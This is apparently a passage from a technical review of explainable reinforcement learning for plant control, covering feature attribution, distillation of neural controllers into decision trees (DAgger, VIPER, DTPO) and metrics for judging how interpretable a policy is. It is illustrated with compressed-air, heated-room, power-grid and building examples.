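Bezold and colleagues compared two explanation methods, SHAP and gradients, but did not score them. The two methods mostly ranked the inputs in the same order. This agreement is less robust evidence than they suggest, because they applied both methods to the same network on randomly generated states, and the methods could share the same errors. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor above the next step's demand, while the gradients ranked it below. A test of attribution fidelity, which alters the disputed inputs and measures the effect on the action,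 could have helped settle this disagreement.

Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a network after only five rounds of training. The level of the first compressor ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They call this incorrect and conclude that attributions are informative only once a controller performs reasonably well. But a badly trained network may depend on the wrong input, in which case the attribution is correct and useful to an engineer looking for the fault. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they judge the controller by whether its explanation is plausible and dismiss an implausible explanation because the controller is bad.

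### Explaining an action by its expected costs

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) explains an action by its expected future reward instead of the controller's inputs. In one example, a video streaming controller chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of a video. Its reward increases with quality and decreases with changes in quality and with stalling. At two moments with very similar histories, the controller chose medium quality at the first and high quality at the second. LIME listed much the same inputs for both choices, including recent transmission times and the amount of video in the buffer. CrystalBox showed that high quality would have led to more stalling at the first moment but not at the second.

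CrystalBox is a form of reward decomposition, but the designer does not have to build it in before training. It needs only a reward that is a sum of known parts. For each part c, a second network learns to predict the expected return

Q_c(s, a) = r_c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q_c(s′, π(s′)) ]

where r_c is the immediate reward from that part and s′ is the next state. To collect examples, CrystalBox runs the finished controller in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. Some runs begin with an action chosen for exploration, so that the second network can also predict the results of alternatives. The controller itself stays unchanged. However, the second network is also a black box, and its predictions may be wrong. Patel and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the predicted returns and those that follow in recordings not used for training.

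The compressed-air plant meets the main requirements. Its reward has three parts that the simulator can calculate every five seconds, and the recorded air demand can take the place of recorded network conditions. An explanation of why the controller leaves the on-off compressor running might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Expected return | Leave it on | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −60 | −52 |
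| Excess pressure | −6 | −1 |
| Switching | 0 | −18 |
| Total | −66 | −71 |

Switching off would save 13 points on energy and pressure but add 18 in switching penalties. None of the three steps in the compressed-air study could reveal this reason for not switching off, because the count of recent switches is not among the inputs.

CrystalBox assumes that the recorded conditions would have been the same whatever the controller did, so the method transfers less well where the controller influences them. Air demand only roughly satisfies this assumption, since leaks lose more air at higher pressure. In the heated room, outdoor temperature satisfies it, but window opening may not, since people may open a window because the heater has made the room too warm.

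Access to a simulator is another obstacle. Patel and colleagues point out that simulators and recordings are public for most of the computer systems they have in mind, whereas Bezold and colleagues had to keep their compressor data confidential. Rare events such as a compressor failure would also be hard to predict from two weeks of recordings. CrystalBox can report only penalties that the reward contains. The reward as printed has no penalty for low pressure, so CrystalBox could not warn an operator that the tools were about to run short of air.

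## Neural controllers of a power grid and a building rewritten as decision trees

An engineer can distil a neural controller into a decision tree either to replace the network or to explain it. A tree can run a plant well without choosing the same actions as the network, so a tree that works as a replacement may not explain the network accurately. For example, a 199-node tree kept a simulated power grid running longer than the network it imitated, although it chose a different action in about a fifth of the states tested.

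### Copying a network into a tree

In the simplest form of distillation, the experimenter runs the network in a simulator, records each state with the action the network chose, and fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. A common fitting method is CART (classification and regression trees), which adds one test at a time. At each node it looks for the test that makes the two resulting groups of examples as uniform as possible. It can measure how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity,

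1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of examples with action k.

Suppose ten recorded states of the heated room include six with the heater off and four with it at 2 kW. Their impurity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The test "is the price above 30 cents?" puts five of the "off" states in one group, which has an impurity of 0. The other group has one "off" state and four at 2 kW, with an impurity of 0.32. The average is 0.16, so the test removes two thirds of the impurity. CART compares tests this way, keeps the one that removes the most impurity, and repeats the procedure within each group until the tree reaches its size limit.

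A tree that fits the network's records well can still fail when it controls the plant. Suppose a network heats a room before the price rises at seven, and a tree is trained on its records. Between five and seven, the tree sets the heater to 2 kW if the room is above 21.1 °C and to 1 kW otherwise. From 7:00 to 7:30, it switches the heater off. On the network's records it makes only one error a day, choosing 1 kW instead of 2 kW at five o'clock, when the room is at 21 °C. But when the tree controls the heater, this error cools the room, which then never reaches 21.1 °C, so the tree stays at 1 kW. By seven the room is at 19 °C. The tree then switches the heater off, as the network always did at that hour, and by half past seven the room is at 17.7 °C.

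Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how such errors can accumulate. If a copy errs with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average when it runs on its own for T steps. For a day of 96 quarter-hours and an error rate of 1%, that is up to 92 mistakes, compared with about one if errors did not accumulate.

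Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects examples from the states that the copy reaches. For a tree, it works as follows:

1. Run the network and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree control the plant and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

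After a set number of rounds, the experimenter keeps the tree that performed best in validation. In the heated room, the second round would include 19 °C at seven o'clock, for which the network might output 3 kW. The next tree would have an example showing that it should not always switch the heater off at seven.

Ross and colleagues prove that with DAgger the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Their proof assumes a learning method with a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so DAgger is sensible for trees but lacks that guarantee. DAgger also relies on the network's outputs in states that the network would avoid. Those outputs may be poor, and the tree will copy them.

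### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some mistakes cost far more than others. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed from DAgger, takes this into account. It gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected return if the network chooses every action, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller takes action a once and the network chooses afterwards. The weight is the expected return lost by taking the worst available action once. For a network that always takes the action with the highest Q, this equals the quantity HIGHLIGHTS uses to select important states.

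VIPER follows the same loop as DAgger, but before each fit it draws a new training set from the collected examples, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst heater power would lose 1 cent on a mild night with constant prices and 12 cents just before a price rise. Examples from before the price rise would then appear about 12 times as often in the training set, so an error there would count 12 times as much. Because the weight depends on the worst action, it can overstate the loss from a likely error. The worst choice before the price rise may be to switch the heater off, while a tree's likely error is to choose 1 kW instead of 2 kW.

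Bastani and colleagues illustrate the need for weights with an artificial task and two candidate policies. The first disagrees with the ideal policy in only a tiny share of states but earns no reward. The second disagrees in a large share of states but earns almost the full reward. Weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses selects the second policy, whereas simply counting disagreements would select the first.

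In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. VIPER trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes achieved perfect scores at balancing a pole on a cart, at a toy version of the video game *Pong*, and at the original *Pong* with the positions of the ball and paddles as inputs. The main aim was verification. For the toy game, they wrote the tree and the motion of the ball as linear inequalities and had a solver search for a game that the tree would lose. The solver found one, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. An engineer could search for failures of a heating controller in the same way if she had a model of the room.

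VIPER needs Q-values, which networks trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) do not supply. For these networks, it uses the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action. Differences in these probabilities may not match how much a wrong action would reduce the total reward. For example, a poorly trained network can assign a high probability to one action when the choice makes little difference.

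### A controller to use or an explanation to read

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that researchers often fail to decide what their tree is for. He starts from Zhou's 2004 point about classifiers that when a neural network gives a wrong answer, a rule that imitates it can match either the network or the truth, but not both. Researchers should therefore choose between accuracy and fidelity instead of looking for a compromise.

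For controllers, Bewley replaces accuracy with closed-loop performance, because there is no list of correct actions. If the tree is meant to replace the network, researchers should judge it by the return it achieves when it controls the plant. The network is then only a source of training examples, and a tree that avoids the network's mistakes is better than an exact copy. If the tree is meant to explain a network that stays in use, they should judge it by fidelity. A tree that performs better than the network is then a bad result, because it hides the network's faults from the people who rely on the network.

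Surrogate fidelity also depends on the states used to measure it. With n states in each set, two versions are

F_net = (1/n) · Σ over s in D_net of 1[π_tree(s) = π_net(s)]

F_tree = (1/n) · Σ over s in D_tree of 1[π_tree(s) = π_net(s)]

D_net contains the states that the network reaches when it controls the plant, and D_tree contains the states that the tree reaches. The term in brackets is 1 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the heated room, the tree with one error in 96 states has an F_net of 99%. When the tree is in control, the network would choose a different action at every step from five until half past seven. These are ten of the day's 96 steps, so F_tree is at most 90%. Fitting a tree to the network's records improves F_net, while DAgger and VIPER aim to improve F_tree.

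Bewley adds a version of fidelity measured only on selected states, such as those that strongly influence the return or bear on a particular question. An engineer studying how the network reacts to an open window could calculate fidelity only for states with an open window. She might find that a tree with a high F_net has low fidelity in those states, because windows are seldom open in winter.

Bewley's most striking evidence is an earlier experiment in which he and colleagues trained decision trees to copy several car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policies in more than 99.9% of the test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. The test states came from the original policies' driving, so the agreement figure is F_net and is weak evidence of what a tree does once it has drifted to another part of the road. Bewley also cites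 a study by Coppens and colleagues, who copied a network that plays a *Mario* game. Their tree earned about 30% less reward than the network, and doubling its size by increasing the depth from six to seven brought no improvement.

He goes further and says that testing an explanatory tree in closed loop at all is the wrong perspective. This is too strict, because two identical policies earn the same return on average, so a clear gap in performance proves that the tree and the network differ somewhere that matters. An engineer who reads a tree with 99.9% agreement would want to know that its few errors lead to crashes. Equal performance, however, does not prove that the tree matches the network, because two controllers can perform equally well for different reasons.

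He also seems wrong to criticise Bastani and colleagues for analysing their tree to prove properties of the network. They verified the tree itself and proposed using it as the controller, which is a legitimate case of building a replacement.

### A power grid with 14 substations

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tested decision trees in closed loop on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Every five minutes, the controller chooses among 219 actions. It relieves overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations to reroute power. The most important quantity is each line's load relative to its thermal limit. A line that stays above its limit may disconnect, which shifts its power to other lines and can lead to a blackout.

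They trained a neural network with PPO for 200,000 steps, then ran it and recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state they sampled three actions from the network's action probabilities, so the same state could appear in the training data with different actions. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 end points, or leaves, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. They collected states only from the network's runs and did not use DAgger's loop, so neither model was trained on the states its own errors led to.

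The closed-loop test had 100 episodes, each lasting up to three weeks (6,048 steps). For comparison, Dmitruka and Freivalds ran an agent that never acts.

| | No action | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | – | – | 199 | 190,628 |
| Chooses the network's most probable action | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Chooses one of the network's three most probable actions | – | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
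| Episodes completed, of 100 | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Average survival (steps) | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 | 4,728 |
| Average reward | 1,822 | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Computing time per step, with simulator | 3.83 ms | 3.15 ms | 3.00 ms | 3.15 ms |

When the tree replaced this network, it completed 22 more episodes and earned 23% more reward. The forest performed almost identically, although it agreed with the network much less often. This supports Bewley's view that agreement is a poor guide to closed-loop performance.

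Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that their network had not finished learning, so the result does not show that trees control grids better than neural networks in general. They suggest that the network sometimes picked a worse action because it chose at random among actions with similar probabilities, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. A network that always took its most probable action might therefore have come closer to the tree's performance, but they did not include one among the four agents they compared.

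The task may also have been easy to compress. In stressed states the network used 149 of the 219 actions, but it chose the two that reconfigure substations 8 and 3 far more often than the rest. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the reconfiguration of substation 8. A useful baseline would be a rule that always chooses this action, measured by how long the grid survives and how often the rule agrees with the network. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much the tree's other tests contribute to the 78.3% agreement.

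The tree is much less convincing as an explanation of the network. In stressed states, it differs from the network's preferred action more than one time in five. Dmitruka and Freivalds also shuffled the values of each input to see which ones the models relied on. The network relied mainly on line loadings, and the tree on the existing connections in the substations. Shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, as they are in a grid. But if the result is right, an operator who read the tree would learn a workable way to run the grid but get the wrong idea of what the network responds to.

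The reported times do not support the abstract's claim that the trees need a fraction of the network's computation. The tree was only about 5% faster per step than the network, and the agent that does nothing was the slowest. The simulator probably took up most of the measured time, so comparing the controllers would require timing their decisions separately.

Dmitruka and Freivalds are more cautious about safety. In one episode the tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows temporary overloads, so this did not count as a failure, and it was not apparent from the high total reward. They warn that the tree may miss small but important differences between states. Rules based on connections may also fail when the same connections occur with different electrical loads. In another episode all four agents failed at about the same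 time. For real use they recommend filters that block dangerous actions, checks for the loss of a line, a way to detect unfamiliar states, and a conservative controller that takes over in those states. They did not formally verify the tree, and they tested it on only one small grid.

### A building controller with 37 inputs

Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, applied decision trees and feature attribution to a controller for an office building's heating and ventilation. The work is a diploma thesis at TU Wien, not a peer-reviewed paper. Stippel and colleagues had trained the controller with PPO in a building simulator. Its 37 inputs include temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and power use in several zones, and it chooses a control strategy and target values for temperature, humidity and fresh air.

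Stieger had recordings of the controller's decisions but could not run the simulator. He fitted one tree to the choice of strategy and another to the target values, each with a depth of six and therefore at most 64 leaves. He fitted them on two years of recordings and tested them on the following year. Without the simulator, the test could only measure F_net, so nobody knows how warm the building would be or how much energy it would use with the trees in control.

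He also used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline state to the actual state. Both the attributions and the trees put carbon dioxide first. Stieger argues that this is because carbon dioxide indicates whether people are in a room, and an empty room does not need to be comfortable. This is plausible, and an engineer could test it in the simulator by raising the carbon dioxide level in an empty zone.

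Stieger tested whether the controller needs all its sensors by keeping the nine most important inputs and replacing the other 28 with their long-term averages. Doing without those 28 inputs would cut the number of sensors by 76%. The table compares the outputs of the original network with those of the trees and of the network given these averages.

| Compared with the original network | Trees with all 37 inputs | Network with nine inputs |
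|---|---|---|
| Same control strategy | 90% | 97% |
| Average difference in temperature targets | 0.78 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Average difference in humidity targets | 3.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Average difference in share of fresh air | 12 points | 4 points |

The masked network had lower average errors than the tree but was less accurate for six of the nine individual target values, although Stieger writes that its errors are consistently lower. Errors also differed widely between zones, which the averages don't show. The tree's temperature target was off by 1.8 °C in one zone and by 0.3 °C in another.

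Using fewer sensors looks promising on recorded data, but Stieger did not test it in operation. In closed loop, a different temperature target would change the room's temperature, humidity and power use, which would change the controller's later inputs. The recordings cannot show whether the errors would grow as they did in the heated room.

His experiments on standard simulated tasks, where he could retrain controllers with fewer inputs, give reason for caution. For balancing a pole on a cart, the attributions ranked the pole's angle as the least important input. Without it, controllers trained with one algorithm failed to learn the task, while those trained with PPO almost always succeeded. Rankings from decision trees worked better on this task but worse for landing a simulated spacecraft. Overall, 67.8% of runs succeeded when he combined the two rankings, compared with 58.2% for attributions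 alone and 45.4% for trees alone.

Stieger could also run the trees as controllers on the same kind of task. Increasing their depth from two to three raised average agreement with the network from 75.7% to 80.9% and the share of solved runs from 1% to 41%. At a depth of five, agreement was 84.1% and the share of solved runs was 46%. Trees whose agreement differs by only about five points can therefore perform very differently as controllers. He also tried weighting states by the network's confidence or its attributions, but this brought no overall improvement over ordinary CART.

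Stieger describes one building study that appears to run a neural controller and a rule-based one on the same plant. According to him, Cho and Park trained a network to control a cooling system with a heat pump and ice storage, then extracted if-then rules from it that saved almost as much energy. But his reference leads to a different paper, by Choi and colleagues, on rules derived from optimisation for an outdoor-air system, so the claim needs checking against the original. He also mentions that Jiménez-Raboso and colleagues combined surrogate trees with Shapley values and what-if scenarios to explain a building controller.

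### Learning a tree without a network to copy

A tree that will replace the network does not have to imitate it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees made by VIPER perform poorly when a tree cannot approximate the network well. A different tree might still do the task, but imitating the network would not produce it.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train the tree directly by trial and error. Their method, DTPO (decision tree policy optimisation), begins with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs this policy for 10,000 steps, while a neural network estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. DTPO then raises the target probabilities of the better actions, fits a new tree to these targets and keeps it if the objective improves. It repeats this cycle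 up to 1,500 times. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action. The neural network is used only in training, so the finished controller is an ordinary tree.

Vos and Verwer compared decision trees from DTPO and VIPER, each with at most 16 leaves, with two types of neural network on 17 simulated tasks. One was a PPO network, and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q for each action and served as VIPER's teacher. These are the average returns over three training runs on four of the tasks, where higher is better.

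| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Holding a pendulum upright | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Controlling traffic lights at a junction | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | −37.2 |
| Crossing a dangerous 3D grid | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |

On the 3D grid, VIPER copied a network that had learned nothing useful, while DTPO found a good tree without copying a network. On the pendulum task, imitating a network worked far better than learning a tree directly. Vos and Verwer report that a tree beat both neural networks on four of the 17 tasks, but the margin was never larger than about one standard error. Small trees therefore matched the networks on those tasks but fell clearly short on others.

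The number of leaves needed also depended on the task, and an engineer cannot know in advance which kind of task her plant will resemble. Four leaves were enough to balance a pole that starts upright and 16 to control the pendulum, but swinging a hanging pole up and balancing it took at least 64.

When the designer knows every transition probability, exact methods can show how much better a small tree could be. Vos and Verwer's earlier *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses such a method and finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) presents a method that needs only a simulator. It searches all trees up to a given size and returns the one that reaches the goal fastest. With 100 possible tests and four actions, there are 100³ × 4⁴, or 256 million,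 possible trees of a fixed shape with three tests.

The program avoids simulating many of these trees by examining each simulation it runs. Suppose a tree for the heated room tests whether the temperature is at least 19 °C, and during the run the temperature never lies between 19 and 19.5 °C. A tree with the threshold at 19.5 °C would make the same decisions, so the program doesn't need to simulate it. The resulting tree is provably the best for the chosen thresholds and starting states, but only if the plant is deterministic. This guarantee would not hold for a room whose occupants open windows at random.

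### Pruning a tree after distillation

Another approach is to distil a large tree and then remove parts of it. In the preprint *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, distilled from networks for ten simulated control tasks. Before pruning, most of the trees performed about as well as their networks, but the trees for two walking and running tasks earned only 46% and 56% of the networks' reward.

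They tested three ways to prune the tree. One cuts it off at a given depth, and another stops splitting where nearly all the examples have the same action. The third counts how often each node is used while the tree controls the plant. It removes the least-used nodes, runs the tree again, and restores them if the reward falls too far. This third method did best on most tasks, which suggests that closed-loop tests are useful during simplification as well as after it.

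For a spacecraft-landing task, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned an average reward of 237, the one with 116 leaves earned 138, and the one with 32 leaves earned 206. A smaller tree is therefore not always worse, although the results varied so much between episodes that single comparisons are unreliable.

Pruning branches according to their use in test runs is particularly risky for physical equipment. The test runs may never use a branch that handles a burst hose or a failed sensor, so the program could remove it without any loss of reward. The engineer would discover the problem only when the fault occurred. Test runs for pruning should therefore deliberately include rare faults.

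Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves in a tree as a proxy for readability, and say that only user studies can show whether smaller trees are easier to understand. They also cite Freitas and Lipton for the claim that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. But Freitas calls his article a position paper, and Lipton's is a conceptual analysis that warns against assuming trees are transparent.

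Neither the grid study nor the Vienna thesis tested whether readers understood its trees. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider a tree with 100 leaves small enough to inspect directly. Vos and Verwer, who interpreted their own trees, thought a tree limited to 32 leaves might be too large to understand in full.

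## Comparing policies by size, computing time and masking tests

Tests with people could show how large a decision tree a reader can follow, but they are impractical to run on thousands of policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each policy's size in bytes and the time it takes to choose an action. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids human judges, scoring feature attributions by altering a network's inputs and recording how its output changes.

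### Unfolding a policy

Kohler and colleagues base their two measures on Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. They use time per action to estimate the effort of working out one action by hand, and size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. The balanced tree with 10,000 nodes from the heated-room example would compute each action quickly but score badly on size.

These numbers are hard to compare if the policies are stored in different ways. A program can load a linear rule from a file and call a library's "predict" function, which hides the arithmetic. In this folded form, policies of the same type scored almost the same however many parameters they had. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy by rewriting it as plain Python code that performs one simple operation after another in a standard layout. They then run all the unfolded policies on the same processors.

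One of their examples is a linear rule for MountainCar, the task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The policy receives the car's position x and velocity v, and computes a score for each action:

y₀ = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 (push left)

y₁ = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630 (do not push)

y₂ = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 (push right)

It takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, and is rolling right at v = 0.01. Then

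y₀ = −0.4845 − 0.3083 + 0.575 ≈ −0.22

y₁ = 0.1025 + 0.2259 − 0.630 ≈ −0.30

y₂ = 0.3815 + 0.0824 + 0.054 ≈ 0.52

so the policy chooses the third action and pushes right. A person with a calculator can do this in a minute or two, but the result does not show what the policy is trying to do. For that, the reader has to compare the formulas. Subtracting y₀ from y₂ shows that the policy prefers pushing right to pushing left whenever v is greater than about 0.044x + 0.013. At x = −0.5 this threshold is −0.009, so the policy pushes right unless the car is already rolling left at more than that speed. It mostly pushes the car the way it is moving, as one pushes a child on a swing. Neither bytes nor seconds measure the work of finding this out.

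### About 40,000 distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks from a public collection into linear rules, decision trees, oblique trees and small networks. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at each node, while an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of inputs. The trees had from 4 to 128 nodes, and the small networks ranged from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 units. The distillation methods were simple copying, DAgger and the weighted version of DAgger used in VIPER.

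They used eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects instead of pixels. Of the roughly 40,000 policies, some 35,000 are for classic control. The harder tasks have far fewer, with about 5,000 for the robots and only 400 for the Atari games.

For each task, they compared the best policy of each type on reward and on both measures of readability. No type had the best trade-off between reward and readability on every task. On both measures, a small network did best on LunarLander, where the policy lands a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best on *Pong*. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a tree is the right choice for her own plant without trying the alternatives. But the winning network on LunarLander is much smaller than an ordinary black box. Even the largest network in the comparison, assuming two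 layers of 16 units, would have 484 weights on this task, about a tenth as many as the network for the heated room.

Computing time and size can rank trees and networks differently. Trees usually take less time per action, but a network can use fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Simpler policies did not always earn less reward, and on *Pong* only fairly simple ones solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalise.

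The distilled policies almost always matched the networks they were distilled from on classic control tasks, but on average they performed worse on the robots and Atari games. None solved *Seaquest*, which has 180 inputs. The threshold for solving a task is also partly a matter of judgement. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kohler and colleagues lowered the required reward from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the published networks reached only 2,200.

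They also tried to predict how readable a task's best policies would be from the task's features. The number of inputs mattered most, accounting for 81% of the total importance in predicting computing time and 36% in predicting policy size. This makes sense because a rule with four inputs is easier to read than one with 37, but the prediction is based on only sixteen tasks.

Another experiment measured how long a solver took to prove statements such as "the policy never chooses this action in this range of states". Proofs took longer for larger and slower networks. Kohler and colleagues left out trees because trees need different software, so the result supports choosing a smaller network over a larger one, but not a tree over a network.

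### Fast programs that are hard to understand

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures are valid because the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. Those studies found that people understand decision trees more easily than models made of equations, and the time measure gives the same result. The size measure instead fits Lipton's point that a compact network may be easier to understand than a very deep tree. But the user studies they cite concerned classifiers, and Lipton argued his point without testing it in an experiment. If one measure is allowed to match the studies and the other to match Lipton, almost any result would count as confirmation.

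Size also depends on variable names. The unfolded MountainCar program uses "s[0]" for the position and "s[1]" for the velocity. Replacing these with "position" and "velocity" would make the program easier to read, but it would also add bytes, so the program would be rated as harder to read under the size measure.

A more serious problem for physical systems is that both measures ignore the plant. The PI law for the heated room unfolds into a few lines and would score extremely well. But an operator who finds the heater at full power in a warm room cannot explain it from those lines without knowing that someone opened a window hours earlier. In Åström and Murray's textbook process, raising the gain from 5 to 8 makes the loop unstable, yet the new gain changes only one character of the program and leaves its size and computing time the same.

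Large size is still a useful sign that people may find a policy hard to understand. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns scheduling policies as programs and limits their depth to four, partly for this reason. If two trees run a plant equally well, an engineer has good reason to show operators the smaller one first. A comparison in bytes between a tree and a PI law is less trustworthy, because reading each takes a different kind of work.

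### Rebuilding a program from its description

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) includes two programs that list the subsets of a set. One is ordinary code, and the other, which is shorter, won a contest for unreadable programs. The paper proposes a score that should detect this difference in readability.

A language model receives a program and explains it in plain words, without going through it line by line or using programming jargon. Another instance of the model checks for jargon, and a third tries to write the program again from the explanation. The score for a set of n programs is

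LINT = (1/n) · Σ B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction and B measures how alike they behave, from 0 to 1. Each explanation gets five attempts at reconstruction, and the best one counts. The ban on line-by-line explanation is essential. Without it, the model could dictate every weight of a neural network, and the network would get a perfect score although nobody had understood it.

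Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs, which did tasks such as computing factorials, but none of the ten obfuscated ones. The result for the ordinary programs is weak evidence, since GPT-4 could probably write a factorial program from the name of the task alone.

Their test on policies is more informative. They took policies for *MicroRTS*, a strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that do not affect play. The table gives the average share of actions on which the reconstruction agreed with the original.

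| Policies | No useless lines | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a computer | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The score falls as the programs become harder to read, as it should, and is 0.732 for those with the most useless lines. But when Bashir and colleagues compared each computer-written policy with another picked at random from the same set, the two agreed on 73.3% of actions. So for the programs with the most useless lines, the reconstruction made from the explanation was no closer to the original than a randomly picked policy.

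An explanation can also score highly despite a gap. One of the original policies gives top priority to training workers. The reconstruction gives this a lower priority, yet it behaved the same in the test matches because the player has too few resources for any other option at the start of a game. With more resources at the start, the two could have played differently. Likewise, an explanation of a plant controller could omit what the controller does when a sensor fails and still get a perfect score if no sensor failed in the test.

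Bashir and colleagues point out that the language model may know more or less than the intended reader. They also warn that training policies to maximise the score might make the explanations unreadable, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. A stronger model might rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to read. Kohler and colleagues object that querying language models is too slow for large experiments.

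### Masking and disturbing inputs

Researchers can test a feature attribution by changing the inputs it ranks as important. Suppose an attribution for the heated room ranks price first when the network chooses 2 kW. If the network still chooses 2 kW with the price set to zero, the ranking looks doubtful. Researchers cannot unfold or rebuild an attribution, because it does not specify what the controller would do in other states.

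Xiong and colleagues use five measures. They combine the results of the first four over different values of K, the number of inputs changed at once.

| Measure | What the program changes | What it records | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Sets the K most important inputs to zero | Share of states where the action stays the same | Lower |
| AUM | Sets the K least important inputs to zero | Share of states where the action stays the same | Higher |
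| PGI | Adds slight noise to the K most important inputs | Average change in the network's output | Higher |
| PGU | Adds slight noise to the K least important inputs | Average change in the network's output | Lower |
| RIS | Moves the whole state slightly | Largest relative change in the explanation, divided by the relative change in the inputs | Lower |

RIS (relative input stability) measures whether similar states get similar explanations. If a 1% change in the inputs changes the attribution by 3%, the ratio is 3. A method that gave the same attribution for every state would get a perfect score of zero, so RIS is useful only alongside the other measures.

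The benchmark has six games. Four have numerical inputs, including a NetEase basketball game with 520 of them, and two have image inputs. The benchmark compares seven attribution methods on the numerical games, including Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP. TabularSHAP fits a large set of decision trees to the network's recorded decisions and computes Shapley values for the trees instead of the network.

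TabularSHAP was best on seven of the eight masking scores (AIM and AUM on four games). TabularLIME, a version of LIME, was best on four of the eight noise scores (PGI and PGU), gradient-based methods on three and TabularSHAP on one. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by working back through the network's layers, was the most stable on two of the four games.

On balancing a pole on a cart, TabularSHAP came first of the four methods below by masking and last by noise, while the other three kept the same order:

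| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher) | PGI (higher) | PGU (lower) | RIS (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP is clearly the best of the four methods on the masking test. But adding noise to the inputs it labelled unimportant changed the output more than adding noise to those it labelled important. TabularLIME gave a sensible result on the noise test, but masking its important inputs changed the action less often than masking its unimportant ones. Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, which they say lacks a solid theory. The masking test also has a problem, because it sets inputs to zero, which is a real value in these systems rather than a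 missing one. For a pole on a cart, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, and in the heated room, a temperature of zero would mean that the room was freezing.

The scoring also favours methods that can give inputs negative values. Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs once by signed value and once by absolute value, and reported the better result. Methods that produce only positive values get the same ranking both ways. The results also have no error ranges, although some gaps are tiny. On the basketball game, TabularSHAP's AIM was 0.214, which was 0.001 better than TabularLIME's.

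The masking results for the image version of *Pong* look close to chance. Masking the least important parts of the image left the network's action unchanged in only 15% to 17% of cases for all five methods tested. Choosing at random among the six actions would match the original action about 17% of the time.

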